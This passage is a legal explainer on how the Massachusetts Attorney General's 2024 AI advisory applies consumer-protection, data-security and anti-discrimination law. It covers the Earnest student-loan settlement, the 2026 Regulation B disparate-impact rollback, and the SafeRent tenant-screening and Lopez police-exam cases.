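# How the Massachusetts Attorney General's 2024 advisory applies anti-discrimination and data-security law to AI

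## What the advisory says and which laws it relies on

The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2024 advisory on artificial intelligence (AI) is a four-page statement of how existing state law applies to AI. Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell, the state's elected chief law officer, issued it on April 16, 2024 for developers, suppliers and users of AI systems. The *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth’s Consumer Protection* takes the position that state laws apply to AI systems "to the same extent as they apply to any other product". A company cannot avoid those laws by arguing that its system is new, complex or opaque.

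The Attorney General's office said it spelled this out because businesses often use AI where consumers cannot see it, and consumers have no real way to opt out or to test whether a system suits the decision it makes about them. The office also said that suppliers promise accuracy and fairness while calling the same systems a "black box" they do not fully understand. In a press release reposted by the National Consumer Law Center (2024), an advocacy group, Campbell called the advisory "an important notice" and added that "my office intends to enforce these laws accordingly". Leblanc (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Massachusetts official warns AI systems subject to consumer protection, anti-bias laws*, that one aim was to get companies to remove bias before they sell a product, instead of answering for it later.

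The office took its definition of AI from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The advisory covers both generative AI and ordinary algorithmic decision-making, such as a statistical model that scores loan applicants. The revocation changes little, because the office copied the wording into the advisory and the laws the advisory relies on apply whether or not a tool counts as AI.

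The advisory does not define "developer", "supplier" or "user". Chapter 151B, the Massachusetts Anti-Discrimination Law, applies some prohibitions to employers and others to "any person". A software company's duties therefore depend on which of the statute's categories it falls into, regardless of what the company calls itself.

### Data, discrimination and federal law

Much of the advisory applies Chapter 93A, the Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, to false advertising, defective AI products and similar conduct. Chapter 93A bans unfair or deceptive acts in trade. The advisory's last page covers data security, discrimination and federal law.

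The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office based the advisory's treatment of personal data on Chapter 93H, the state's Data Security Law, and on 201 CMR 17.00, the regulation that sets minimum safeguards under it. Anyone who develops, supplies or uses an AI system must take "necessary and appropriate steps" to protect the personal information in it, and must give notice of breaches. "Personal information" here means only a resident's name combined with a Social Security, driver's license or financial account number, so a system that holds only names and browsing histories falls outside this part of the advisory.

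For discrimination, the Attorney General's office relies on section 4 of Chapter 151B, which lists unlawful practices in employment, housing, credit and related fields. The office reads it to forbid AI that discriminates on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race, including systems whose results have "the purpose or effect of disfavoring or disadvantaging a person or group". The word "effect" extends this to companies that never meant to discriminate. The office cites *Lopez v. Commonwealth* (2012), a case about a police promotion exam, in which the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, repeated that section 4 bars "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

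As an example of what the statute covers, the advisory describes algorithms that use discriminatory inputs *and* produce discriminatory results. This wording could mislead readers into thinking that both are required. The press release uses "and/or", which is closer to the case law, because a court that finds an unjustified discriminatory effect does not also need to find something wrong with the input data.

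In the advisory's paragraph on federal law, the Attorney General's office cited 12 U.S.C. 5481 and 5552 as authority for state attorneys general to enforce certain federal statutes. Its example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending. A lender that turns down an applicant must give accurate and specific reasons. The office stated, following a 2023 circular from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), that this requirement applies when the lender uses an AI model.

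### How Chapter 93A takes in other laws

Chapter 93A is broad by design. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office quoted a 1983 decision, *Nei v. Burley*, for the idea that the act's guidelines should "grow and change with the times". The act also lets the Attorney General define unfair or deceptive conduct by regulation, which the office did in *940 CMR 3.00* (2014). Under two paragraphs of that regulation, a company that breaks certain other laws also violates Chapter 93A. Paragraph 3.16(3) covers state and local laws "meant for the protection of the public's health, safety, or welfare", and 3.16(4) covers the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Consumer Credit Protection Act and other federal consumer protection statutes.

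A landlord breaks Chapter 151B if its screening software ranks applicants by their previous ZIP code and so turns away Black applicants at a higher rate, without good reason. If Chapter 151B counts as a law for the public's welfare, 3.16(3) makes the same conduct an unfair or deceptive practice. The Attorney General can then sue under Chapter 93A and seek any remedy that act provides.

Courts accept this kind of reasoning. In *Commonwealth v. Credit Acceptance Corporation*, the Attorney General sued a lender, and the court considered a state rule that limits creditors to two collection calls to a debtor in seven days. The court cited 3.16(3) in concluding that breaking the rule "will constitute" a violation of Chapter 93A.

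In *Klairmont v. Gainsboro Restaurant* (2013), however, the Supreme Judicial Court held that breaking a protective law violates Chapter 93A only if the conduct was itself unfair or deceptive and took place in trade or commerce, so the link is less automatic than the regulation suggests. The advisory likewise states only that a violation of Chapter 151B "may" be an unfair and deceptive practice and "may" bring liability.

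The office also quoted 3.16(3) without its closing words, which limit the paragraph to laws "intended to provide the consumers of this Commonwealth protection". Tenants easily count as consumers, since the regulation defines "buyer" to include a renter, but job applicants do not fit the term well. In *Lopez*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court also repeated that Chapter 151B, where it applies, is the "exclusive remedy for employment discrimination", except for claims rooted in older tort law or the constitution. The workers in that case had added a parallel claim under another civil rights statute, so the passage does not settle what the Attorney General may do. Still, a Chapter 93A suit over a biased hiring tool would face objections that a suit over a biased tenant score would not.

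Chapter 93H, the state's data-security law, connects directly to Chapter 93A. Section 6 authorizes the Attorney General to sue under section 4 of Chapter 93A to remedy violations of the data-security law, which makes this the firmest connection in the advisory.

Federal law is relevant in two ways. One is through 3.16(4), which names the Consumer Credit Protection Act. ECOA is part of that act, so a lender that breaks ECOA also risks a claim under Chapter 93A. In a 2014 debt-collection case, *McDermott v. Marcus, Errico, Emmer & Brooks*, a federal appeals court similarly held that breaches of the federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act are in themselves violations of Chapter 93A, according to FindLaw's *Daily Opinion Summaries* (2014). The court relied on the wording of the federal act, so the holding does not extend to every federal statute.

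The other route is a suit under federal law itself. Section 5552 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code lets a state attorney general sue in state or federal court to enforce the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, and the definitions in section 5481 connect that act to older statutes such as ECOA. Against a national bank or federal savings association, a state can enforce only regulations that the CFPB wrote under the 2010 act, not the act itself. The state must normally send the CFPB its complaint before filing, and the CFPB may then join the case, move it to federal court and appeal the result.

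### What the Attorney General can obtain

Under Section 4 of Chapter 93A, a court can order a company to stop the practice and to return money or property to people who lost it. If the company knew or should have known that it was violating Chapter 93A, the court can add a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, plus the state's reasonable costs of investigation and litigation, including attorneys' fees. If the company later violates the court's order, the penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

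The statute does not specify how to count violations when one model makes the same mistake many times. If a court counted each of 1,000 rejected applicants separately, the maximum penalty would be $5 million. The advisory also makes the "should have known" test easier to meet. A company that deployed a discriminatory system after April 2024 will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to think Chapter 93A applied, because the Attorney General had publicly said it did.

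Before suing, the Attorney General must usually give the company five days' notice and a chance to confer. *Section 5* allows the Attorney General to accept an assurance of discontinuance instead of suing. This is a written promise to stop a practice, which is filed with the Suffolk Superior Court and may include restitution. Campbell's office used one in 2025 to settle with Earnest, a student-loan company. The Attorney General can reopen the matter at any time, and evidence that the company broke its promise counts as initial proof that it violated Chapter 93A.

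Private parties can sue under the act as well. They can seek triple damages and attorney's fees, as Welnicki warns property owners.

### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Massachusetts law recognizes two ways to prove discrimination. Intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, requires proof that the defendant treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A landlord who set up tenant-screening software to mark down Black applicants would be liable on this theory. Disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on their face but, in the words of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Lopez*, "fall more harshly on one group than another". The plaintiff does not have to prove a discriminatory motive, which matters a great deal for AI because a model can learn to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race without being told to.

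A harmful effect alone does not decide the case. Proof usually goes in this order:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity for a protected group.
2. The defendant can answer that the practice serves a legitimate need. In employment, this means showing that a test or criterion relates to the job.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another method would meet the same need with less harm to the group.

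Housing plaintiffs face a demanding version of step one. The leading case is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Burbank Apartments Tenant Association & others vs. William M. Kargman & others* (2016). The owners of a 173-unit development in Boston let a federal subsidy contract covering 67 apartments expire, and tenants argued that this would harm people of color and other protected groups most. The court agreed that such claims can proceed under the housing provisions of Chapter 151B, even against an owner who has complied with every other statute, regulation and contract. But it required "robust causality", meaning that the plaintiff must tie the disparity to the defendant's own policy and cannot rely on statistics alone. The tenants lost because 129 households qualified for vouchers after the contract ended, nearly twice the number of apartments it had covered, so they could not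 show that the decision had caused the harm they alleged.

The last step gives a defendant a reason to look for alternatives before anyone sues. Bowditch's *SJC Clarifies “Disparate Impact” Housing Discrimination in Massachusetts*, a law firm's note on the decision, describes the alternative as one that would serve the landlord's business needs with less effect on protected tenants. For an AI system, the alternative could be a model that predicts missed rent about as well without using the ZIP code.

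The advisory treats the "purpose or effect" standard as applying to all of section 4. By the time the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided *Burbank*, it had accepted disparate impact in employment and housing, but it noted that it had not considered whether the theory covers section 4 "in its entirety". The court's reasoning still favors the broad reading. It looked at whether a provision's wording concerns the consequences of conduct as well as the state of mind behind it, and the legislature has told courts to construe Chapter 151B liberally.

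### What the advisory leaves to other law

The advisory creates no new duty. The Attorney General's office could have written a regulation, as it did with 940 CMR 3.00, but it chose to issue guidance on existing rules. A company that ignores the advisory breaks the law only if it breaks one of those rules.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also does not tell companies how to check a system for bias. It sets no statistical threshold and requires no audits or records of testing. Leblanc reported that regulators also wanted companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an algorithm, but the advisory contains no general rule requiring this. Its only worked example of discrimination law is the lender that must explain a denial. It does not mention landlords or employers, so its application to housing and jobs comes from Chapter 151B itself. The office expected to amend or expand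 the advisory as AI and the law changed.

*Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024), published by the law firm Orrick three days after the advisory, called the advisory the first guidance of its kind from a state attorney general and predicted that others would follow. The attorneys general of Oregon, New Jersey and California had issued their own by January 2025.

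Federal agencies had already made the same basic argument. On April 4, 2024, twelve days before Campbell issued the advisory, they published the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which states that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". It names nine federal bodies with relevant powers, including the CFPB and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

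The federal statement explains more about how discrimination gets into a system. It lists unrepresentative or historically biased data, models too opaque for anyone to check, and developers who misjudge where customers will use their tools. It also covers housing and employment directly, with examples such as a Justice Department court filing on tenant screening. But it describes how federal agencies would use their own powers, and a new administration can use them differently. Campbell's claims under Chapters 93A, 93H and 151B do not depend on how the federal agencies act, and section 5552 of the U.S. Code expressly preserves a state's authority to sue under its own law.

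## Credit: the Earnest student-loan settlement

In 2025, Attorney General Campbell's office applied existing law to a lender's scoring models. On July 10 it announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans, over the company's underwriting, or how it decided who got a loan and at what price. Earnest signed an assurance of discontinuance, so the office never sued and no judge ruled on the claims. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law.

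*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) links the case to the office's 2024 advisory and says that Earnest's models could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

### How Earnest decided on loans

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes three stages in Earnest's automated process: "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The prescreen and quick-decline stages included knockout rules, fixed conditions that an applicant must meet to remain under consideration. Earnest's models also scored applicants to recommend whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

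The office called these tools "Artificial Intelligence Models", but it defined the term to include any algorithmic program Earnest used for automated underwriting decisions. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard, a table of points whose variables and weights people chose by hand, based on what they thought would predict default. That is much simpler technology than "AI" usually suggests, but the advisory still applies because it covers ordinary algorithmic decision-making.

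### What the office alleged

Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the Cohort Default Rate of the applicant's school, a U.S. Department of Education figure for the average rate at which a school's borrowers default. The Attorney General's office alleged that using this rate penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, in both approvals and loan terms.

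In a hypothetical example, a lender gives each applicant points for income, debts and payment history, then adds points for the school, with fewer for schools with higher default rates. It approves anyone with at least 75 points. Ana and Ben have identical finances and get 65 points each before their schools are counted. Ana's school has a default rate of 3% and adds 15 points, while Ben's has a rate of 12% and adds 5. The lender approves Ana with 80 points and rejects Ben with 70 because of how other people from his school repaid their loans.

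Suppose that 100 White and 100 Black people apply, all with those same finances. Of these, 80 White applicants and 50 Black applicants went to schools like Ana's, so the approval rates are 80% and 50%. Black applicants are approved at about 63% of the rate for White applicants (0.50 ÷ 0.80), although the lender never recorded anyone's race.

A ratio like this does not settle a disparate-impact case. The lender could still argue that school default rates help it predict repayment, and a challenger could propose a less harmful predictor. The office published no approval rates for Earnest, so outsiders cannot tell how large the alleged disparity was.

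A more direct allegation was that, until June 30, 2023, Earnest automatically rejected non-citizens who did not have at least a green card, which shows permanent residence. It applied this rule at the prescreen stage, before applicants had submitted a full application or Earnest had assessed whether they could repay.

The office also objected to how staff made decisions. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the models on approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors but no written policy on how to balance them. If an applicant's score meant a higher rate, for instance, an underwriter could offer better terms because the applicant worked at a top law firm. The office alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes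 as a result.

These human choices then influenced later models. The office alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, a product it launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model can reproduce a bias even after the company removes the input that caused it. If past decisions favored graduates of certain schools, the new model could learn the same preference from another variable that is correlated with the school.

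According to the office, Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact or its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. Company policy required a written certification that each new underwriting criterion met its fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one.

Much of this conduct ended before the advisory came out in April 2024. Earnest had dropped the green-card rule ten months earlier and the default-rate input more than six years earlier. The office could still raise these practices because it relied on existing statutes, not on the advisory. But in court, Earnest could have argued that the claims came too late. The Attorney General generally has four years to sue under Chapter 93A, although agreements between the parties or late discovery can extend that period.

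### Rejection letters and Circular 2023-03

As its example from federal law, the advisory cited ECOA, which requires lenders to explain a rejection in what is called an adverse action notice, even when they use an AI model.

The office's allegations show how a lender can break the rule with software as simple as a drop-down menu. When Earnest's employees rejected an application manually, they chose one to three reasons from the menu. Several versions left out some educational variables, even though Earnest's models used the school's default rate, its rank and the type of degree. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one.

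Earnest also used a model to generate reasons for rejecting applications, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had rejected the application without knowing how that model had reached its result. An applicant whose school had lowered their score could get a letter that gave a different reason, and might then try to fix the wrong problem.

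The CFPB had already warned lenders about this kind of mistake. Its *Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) says that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons do not match the real ones. Under the circular, the stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

The circular's current status is less clear. By July 2026, the CFPB's web page for the circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), showed only the words "Content has been archived", with no mention of withdrawal. Lenders must give specific reasons whether or not the circular was withdrawn, because that duty comes from ECOA and from section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA. The circular only explained how the CFPB interpreted them.

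### Three uses of Chapter 93A

The office brought every claim under Chapter 93A, but it used the act in three ways.

The office alleged that the default-rate input, the green-card rule and the inaccurate notices breached ECOA, and argued that these breaches also violated Chapter 93A. Claims of this kind cover only violations of ECOA, so they would cover less if federal law were narrowed.

The office also alleged that discrimination is itself unfair. It made this separate claim about the default-rate input, which it said discriminated by race. It also called the green-card rule an unfair and deceptive practice in itself, and it challenged the staff overrides without citing ECOA.

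Finally, the office treated Earnest's failure to test as an unfair or deceptive practice. This is its most ambitious claim, because neither ECOA nor the advisory expressly requires disparate-impact testing. The argument for it is that only the lender can find a problem in its model, because applicants cannot inspect it. The office added that Earnest had advertised its underwriting technology and that consumers reasonably expected the company to use it lawfully. A lender could reply that this makes it liable for not testing even if there was no unlawful disparity. Because Earnest settled, no court has decided between these positions.

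### What Chapter 151B covers in lending

The assurance does not allege any violation of Chapter 151B, even though the advisory relies on that law for discrimination. The wording of the statute offers a likely explanation. Section 4 deals with credit in three paragraphs that protect different groups:

- **Paragraph 3B** covers mortgages and other home-related loans. It bans discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, age, disability and several other traits.
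- **Paragraph 10** covers credit in general and protects people who receive public assistance or housing subsidies.
- **Paragraph 14** also covers credit in general. It protects people on the basis of sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, marital status and age.

Of these paragraphs, only the one on home lending lists race and national origin. Earnest made student and personal loans, so a Black applicant who lost points because of a school's default rate would have no obvious claim under any of these paragraphs. The advisory says generally that Chapter 151B forbids discriminatory AI, but it does not mention this gap, which also affects car loans and credit cards.

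### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest agreed to pay the $2.5 million to the state. The Attorney General may use the money to compensate borrowers but does not have to. Most of the other terms concern how Earnest builds and checks its models:

- **Testing:** Earnest must test its underwriting models and knockout rules for fair-lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update.
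- **Inventory:** It must keep a list of its models, with the algorithms and data used to train each one, its parameters, the dates of use and the test results.
- **Explanations:** It must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, meaning models whose decisions people can understand, and that it can check the reasons in every rejection letter.
- **Banned practices:** It may not use a school's default rate or rank as an input, and it must drop the green-card rule. It also may not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.
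- **Oversight:** It must set up an internal team for its algorithms and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions.

Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance, 90 more to fix any problems and another 60 to report to the state. It must then send annual reports for three years.

Metrey (2025) called the settlement "a roadmap for governance expectations" in *No AI Law?*, an article for a law firm. Other lenders can use it that way, but it binds only Earnest, and the office did not say how large a disparity a model may show before it fails the test.

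### The 2026 change to Regulation B

When Earnest settled, Regulation B still recognized disparate impact, which it had called the "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which states that ECOA does not recognize it. The CFPB published this rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The agency was following Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump made it federal policy in April 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Lenders still may not intentionally advantage or disadvantage people by using a neutral criterion as a proxy for race or another protected trait.

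The CFPB argued mainly that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits does not refer to results. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because that act forbids conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which does refer to results. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB considered too weak to outweigh ECOA's text. The CFPB also worried that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race when they design policies, or to avoid policies that would expand access to credit.

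Critics read "on the basis of" differently. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report on ECOA then named *Griggs* as a guide for applying the act. Consumer advocates also told the CFPB that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on whether a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that this provision could refer to different degrees of intent.

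In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under section 805 of the Fair Housing Act. This is a difficulty for the CFPB because section 805 covers home lending and, like ECOA, has no wording about results in its main prohibition. The CFPB replied that section 805 contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has nothing similar. The difference is real, but the Court explained its reading of section 805 only briefly, so judges could reasonably disagree about how much the exemption matters.

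By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact and two more have assumed it. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so they could reject the CFPB's view. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), described the outcome as unclear.

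The CFPB expected the rule to lower lenders' compliance costs but lacked the data to quantify the savings, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. On May 27, 2026, two nonprofit fair-housing and fair-lending groups and two consultancies sued in federal court in Washington, D.C. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the CFPB acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. They also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reported that they did not ask the court for a preliminary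 injunction to stop the rule from taking effect.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. The NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The plaintiffs also object to the rule's narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and to its restrictions on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Neither suit had a reported ruling by early December 2026.

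Even if the plaintiffs win, some lenders may escape liability for what they do in the meantime. ECOA protects a lender that follows a CFPB rule in good faith, even when a court later strikes the rule down.

### Which claims would survive today

The new rule leaves Earnest's settlement in place but would change a similar case about conduct after July 21, 2026. The table separates claims that depend on ECOA from those based only on Chapter 93A.

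| Allegation | Claim based on ECOA | Claim under Chapter 93A alone |
|---|---|---|
| School default rate | Fails without proof of intent | Possible, but untested in court |
| Green-card rule | Weak | Possible, but untested in court |
| Staff overrides | The office made none | Unaffected |
| Inaccurate notices | Survives | Survives |
| No disparate-impact testing | The office made none | Possible, but harder to justify |

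The claim about notices is the strongest, because the CFPB left that part of Regulation B alone.

The green-card claim was already uncertain under federal law. Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status, and the office alleged only that Earnest's rule "created a risk" of a disparate outcome by national origin. The federal position has since moved further from the state's. The CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) announced that the agency and the Justice Department were withdrawing their 2023 guidance on how ECOA applies when lenders consider immigration status. The state could still argue under Chapter 93A that it is unfair to reject people without checking whether they can repay.

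The default-rate claim would change the most. Nothing in the office's allegations suggests that Earnest chose this input to disadvantage Black or Hispanic borrowers, so the ECOA claim would probably fail under the new rule. The state would then have to persuade a court that an unjustified racial disparity is unfair under Chapter 93A even if no other statute forbids it. A lender would have a good counterargument because the legislature listed race in Chapter 151B's paragraph on home loans but left it out of the paragraphs on other credit.

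The NCLC expects the CFPB's interpretation to have little influence on how state courts read their own states' credit discrimination laws. It counts six such laws in Massachusetts. Mortgage applicants are better protected than student borrowers because both paragraph 3B and the federal Fair Housing Act cover race in home lending.

The testing claim also becomes harder to defend. The office presented testing as a way to comply with fair-lending laws such as ECOA, so a lender could now argue that it has no reason to look for unintended effects that ECOA does not forbid. That argument is weaker for companies that also make home loans. One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders would still have to consider the effects of neutral policies because other federal and state laws impose disparate-impact liability.

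## Housing and jobs: when a supplier's tool scores people

Earnest built the models it used to make lending decisions. Many landlords and employers buy a scoring tool from another company, which may have no contact with the people it scores. The Attorney General's office addressed its advisory to both suppliers and users of AI, but Chapter 151B, the state's anti-discrimination law, places many of its duties on employers, landlords and other named groups. Courts have allowed claims against suppliers under two broader provisions, which cover aiding discrimination and interfering with a person's rights.

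### A tenant score that ignored housing vouchers

In May 2022, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, in federal court in Massachusetts. Both are Black women who had housing vouchers, public subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps low-income renters, joined the suit. Louis also sued Metropolitan Management Group, the property manager that had turned her down.

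Judge Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) summarizes the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them. Metropolitan rejected Louis because of her SafeRent Score. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She moved to an apartment that cost $200 more a month, in an area with a high crime rate. A different landlord rejected Douglas but accepted her after a housing advocacy group helped her appeal.

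The score ran from 200 to 800. SafeRent calculated it from credit history, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and evictions. Each landlord chose a minimum score, and SafeRent's system then returned a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions. Landlords could not change the algorithm, and SafeRent did not tell them how much each factor counted.

SafeRent left the voucher out of the calculation. Louis's voucher paid about 69% of her rent. At that rate, if the rent were $2,000, the voucher would cover $1,380 and she would pay $620. An old credit-card debt might help predict whether she would pay her $620, but it wouldn't help predict whether the housing agency would pay the rest.

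The plaintiffs argued that the score therefore overstated the risk of renting to voucher holders, and that its reliance on credit history also hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. They cited median credit scores from October 2021 of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for White consumers.

### Why the discrimination claims went ahead

SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the federal Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords, not SafeRent, decide who gets an apartment.

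The federal government disagreed, and on January 9, 2023, it filed a statement of interest, a brief that gives its view in a case between other parties. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts announced the government's position that the act applies to companies that develop and sell algorithmic screening services to landlords.

Kelley ruled on July 26, 2023 that the Fair Housing Act claims could proceed. The act forbids conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and it does not limit that ban to people who make the final decision. The plaintiffs had also plausibly alleged that SafeRent controlled the decision in practice, since it alone determined how to calculate the scores and Metropolitan had told Louis it could not override the result.

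The state claims needed a different legal basis because the housing paragraphs of section 4 of Chapter 151B cover only the kinds of businesses they list, so they are narrower than the federal act. Kelley turned to section 4(5), which makes it unlawful to "aid, abet, incite, compel or coerce" a violation of the chapter. She relied on *DiLiddo v. Oxford Street Realty* (2007), in which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted that people who play a role in selecting tenants can be liable for aiding discrimination.

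SafeRent also argued that the plaintiffs had no figures showing how many Black, Hispanic or voucher-holding applicants its scores had excluded. Kelley instead accepted the inference that if low credit scores lead to rejections, and these groups tend to have lower credit scores, a tool that relies heavily on credit history will probably reject them more often. She declined to penalize the plaintiffs for not knowing the weight of each factor, because SafeRent kept those weights secret.

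This part of the ruling helps people challenge AI systems they cannot inspect. It also limits a common defense. SafeRent had not created the wealth gap behind the difference in credit scores, but Kelley held that this did not matter because the company had chosen to rely on data that reflected the gap.

However, the ruling only allowed the case to continue. Six days earlier, a federal judge in Connecticut had rejected Fair Housing Act claims against the same company after a trial. That case concerned a different screening product, sold under the company's former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. An earlier ruling had let the case proceed on the plaintiffs' allegations, but the trial evidence did not show that the company had made housing unavailable. A supplier that loses an early ruling can therefore still win if it proves that landlords made the decisions.

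### Why the Chapter 93A claim failed

Kelley dismissed the plaintiffs' claim under Chapter 93A because they had not alleged conduct by SafeRent that was bad enough to be unfair under that act. She wrote that unfair conduct must fall within an established concept of unfairness, be "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and cause substantial injury to consumers. Following a federal appeals court, she added that it must generally be "of an egregious, non-negligent nature".

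SafeRent also argued that Chapter 93A exempts conduct that regulators permit, and federal housing guidance lets landlords consider credit history in some circumstances. Kelley agreed with the plaintiffs that a lawful practice can still be unfair, but their claim failed because they had not alleged egregious conduct.

Kelley's ruling supports the advisory's caution in saying that a violation of Chapter 151B "may" also violate Chapter 93A. A company that builds a harmful score in good faith could be liable for disparate impact under Chapter 151B without doing anything egregious.

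Suppliers could also cite the ruling against the Attorney General. Louis and Douglas sued under section 9 of Chapter 93A, which covers private consumers, while the Attorney General sues under section 4. But both sections enforce the same ban on unfair practices, so a supplier could ask a court to apply Kelley's standard to the state as well.

The Attorney General could reply that state courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of state law. The office could also cite its own regulation, 940 CMR 3.16(3), which Kelley did not discuss. *Klairmont* would still require the office to show that the conduct was unfair or deceptive in itself.

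Timing could also help the state. SafeRent's disputed conduct began years before the advisory, but a supplier that knowingly kept selling a harmful score after April 2024 could hardly call that an innocent mistake.

### What SafeRent agreed to change

The parties signed a settlement on March 28, 2024, less than three weeks before Campbell issued the advisory. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied any wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million was for rejected applicants, administrative costs and awards to the two named plaintiffs, and the rest was for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

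The agreement covered two groups of Massachusetts applicants whom landlords had rejected because of their SafeRent Scores: voucher holders rejected since May 25, 2021, and Black and Hispanic voucher holders rejected since May 25, 2020.

The court gave final approval on November 20, 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, SafeRent agreed to the following limits for at least five years:

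- It may not recommend that a landlord approve or decline a voucher holder on the basis of its scoring model, unless civil rights experts have validated the model for fairness.
- Without that validation, it may give landlords only background information about a voucher holder, with no score.
- It must train its clients on how its scoring models differ and on their limitations for screening voucher holders.

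These terms address the plaintiffs' main complaint, because a landlord who gets no score has to consider the applicant's record directly. But they protect only people with vouchers. A Black applicant without one could still lose an apartment because of a score based on credit history, and the settlement does not resolve whether that would be unlawful.

### Police exams and the duty not to interfere

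*Lopez v. Commonwealth*, which the advisory quotes, is also the state high court's most useful decision on suppliers, although it concerned a multiple-choice exam rather than AI.

The state's human resources division wrote and ran an exam for police officers who wanted to become sergeants. It had 100 questions, and officers needed 70 points to pass. The division ranked passing officers by score, and cities and towns promoted people from the top of the list. Cities and towns could have used their own exams, but nearly all of those in the case used the division's.

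Black and Hispanic officers sued the state and the division. They alleged that minority candidates had scored lower for 20 years, that nobody had shown that the exam predicted performance as a sergeant, and that the division knew about both problems. Much like a company that sells a hiring test, the division scored the candidates and someone else chose whom to promote.

The officers relied on three parts of section 4, and only one claim survived. Duffly (2012), in *Lopez v. Commonwealth*, wrote the court's opinion.

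**Section 4(1)** forbids discrimination by employers. The court dismissed the claim under this section because the division did not employ the officers. It left open whether an organization that controls access to jobs with another employer could count as an indirect employer, but the division did not have enough control to qualify because cities could choose another exam.

**Section 4(4A)** forbids "any person" to interfere with rights that Chapter 151B protects. The court let the claim under this section proceed, rejecting the division's argument that it covers only retaliation or deliberate attempts to take away someone's rights. The court held that plaintiffs can also prove interference through disparate impact. They must show that the defendant used selection criteria that it knew were not reasonably related to job performance and knew had a significant disparate impact on a protected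 group.

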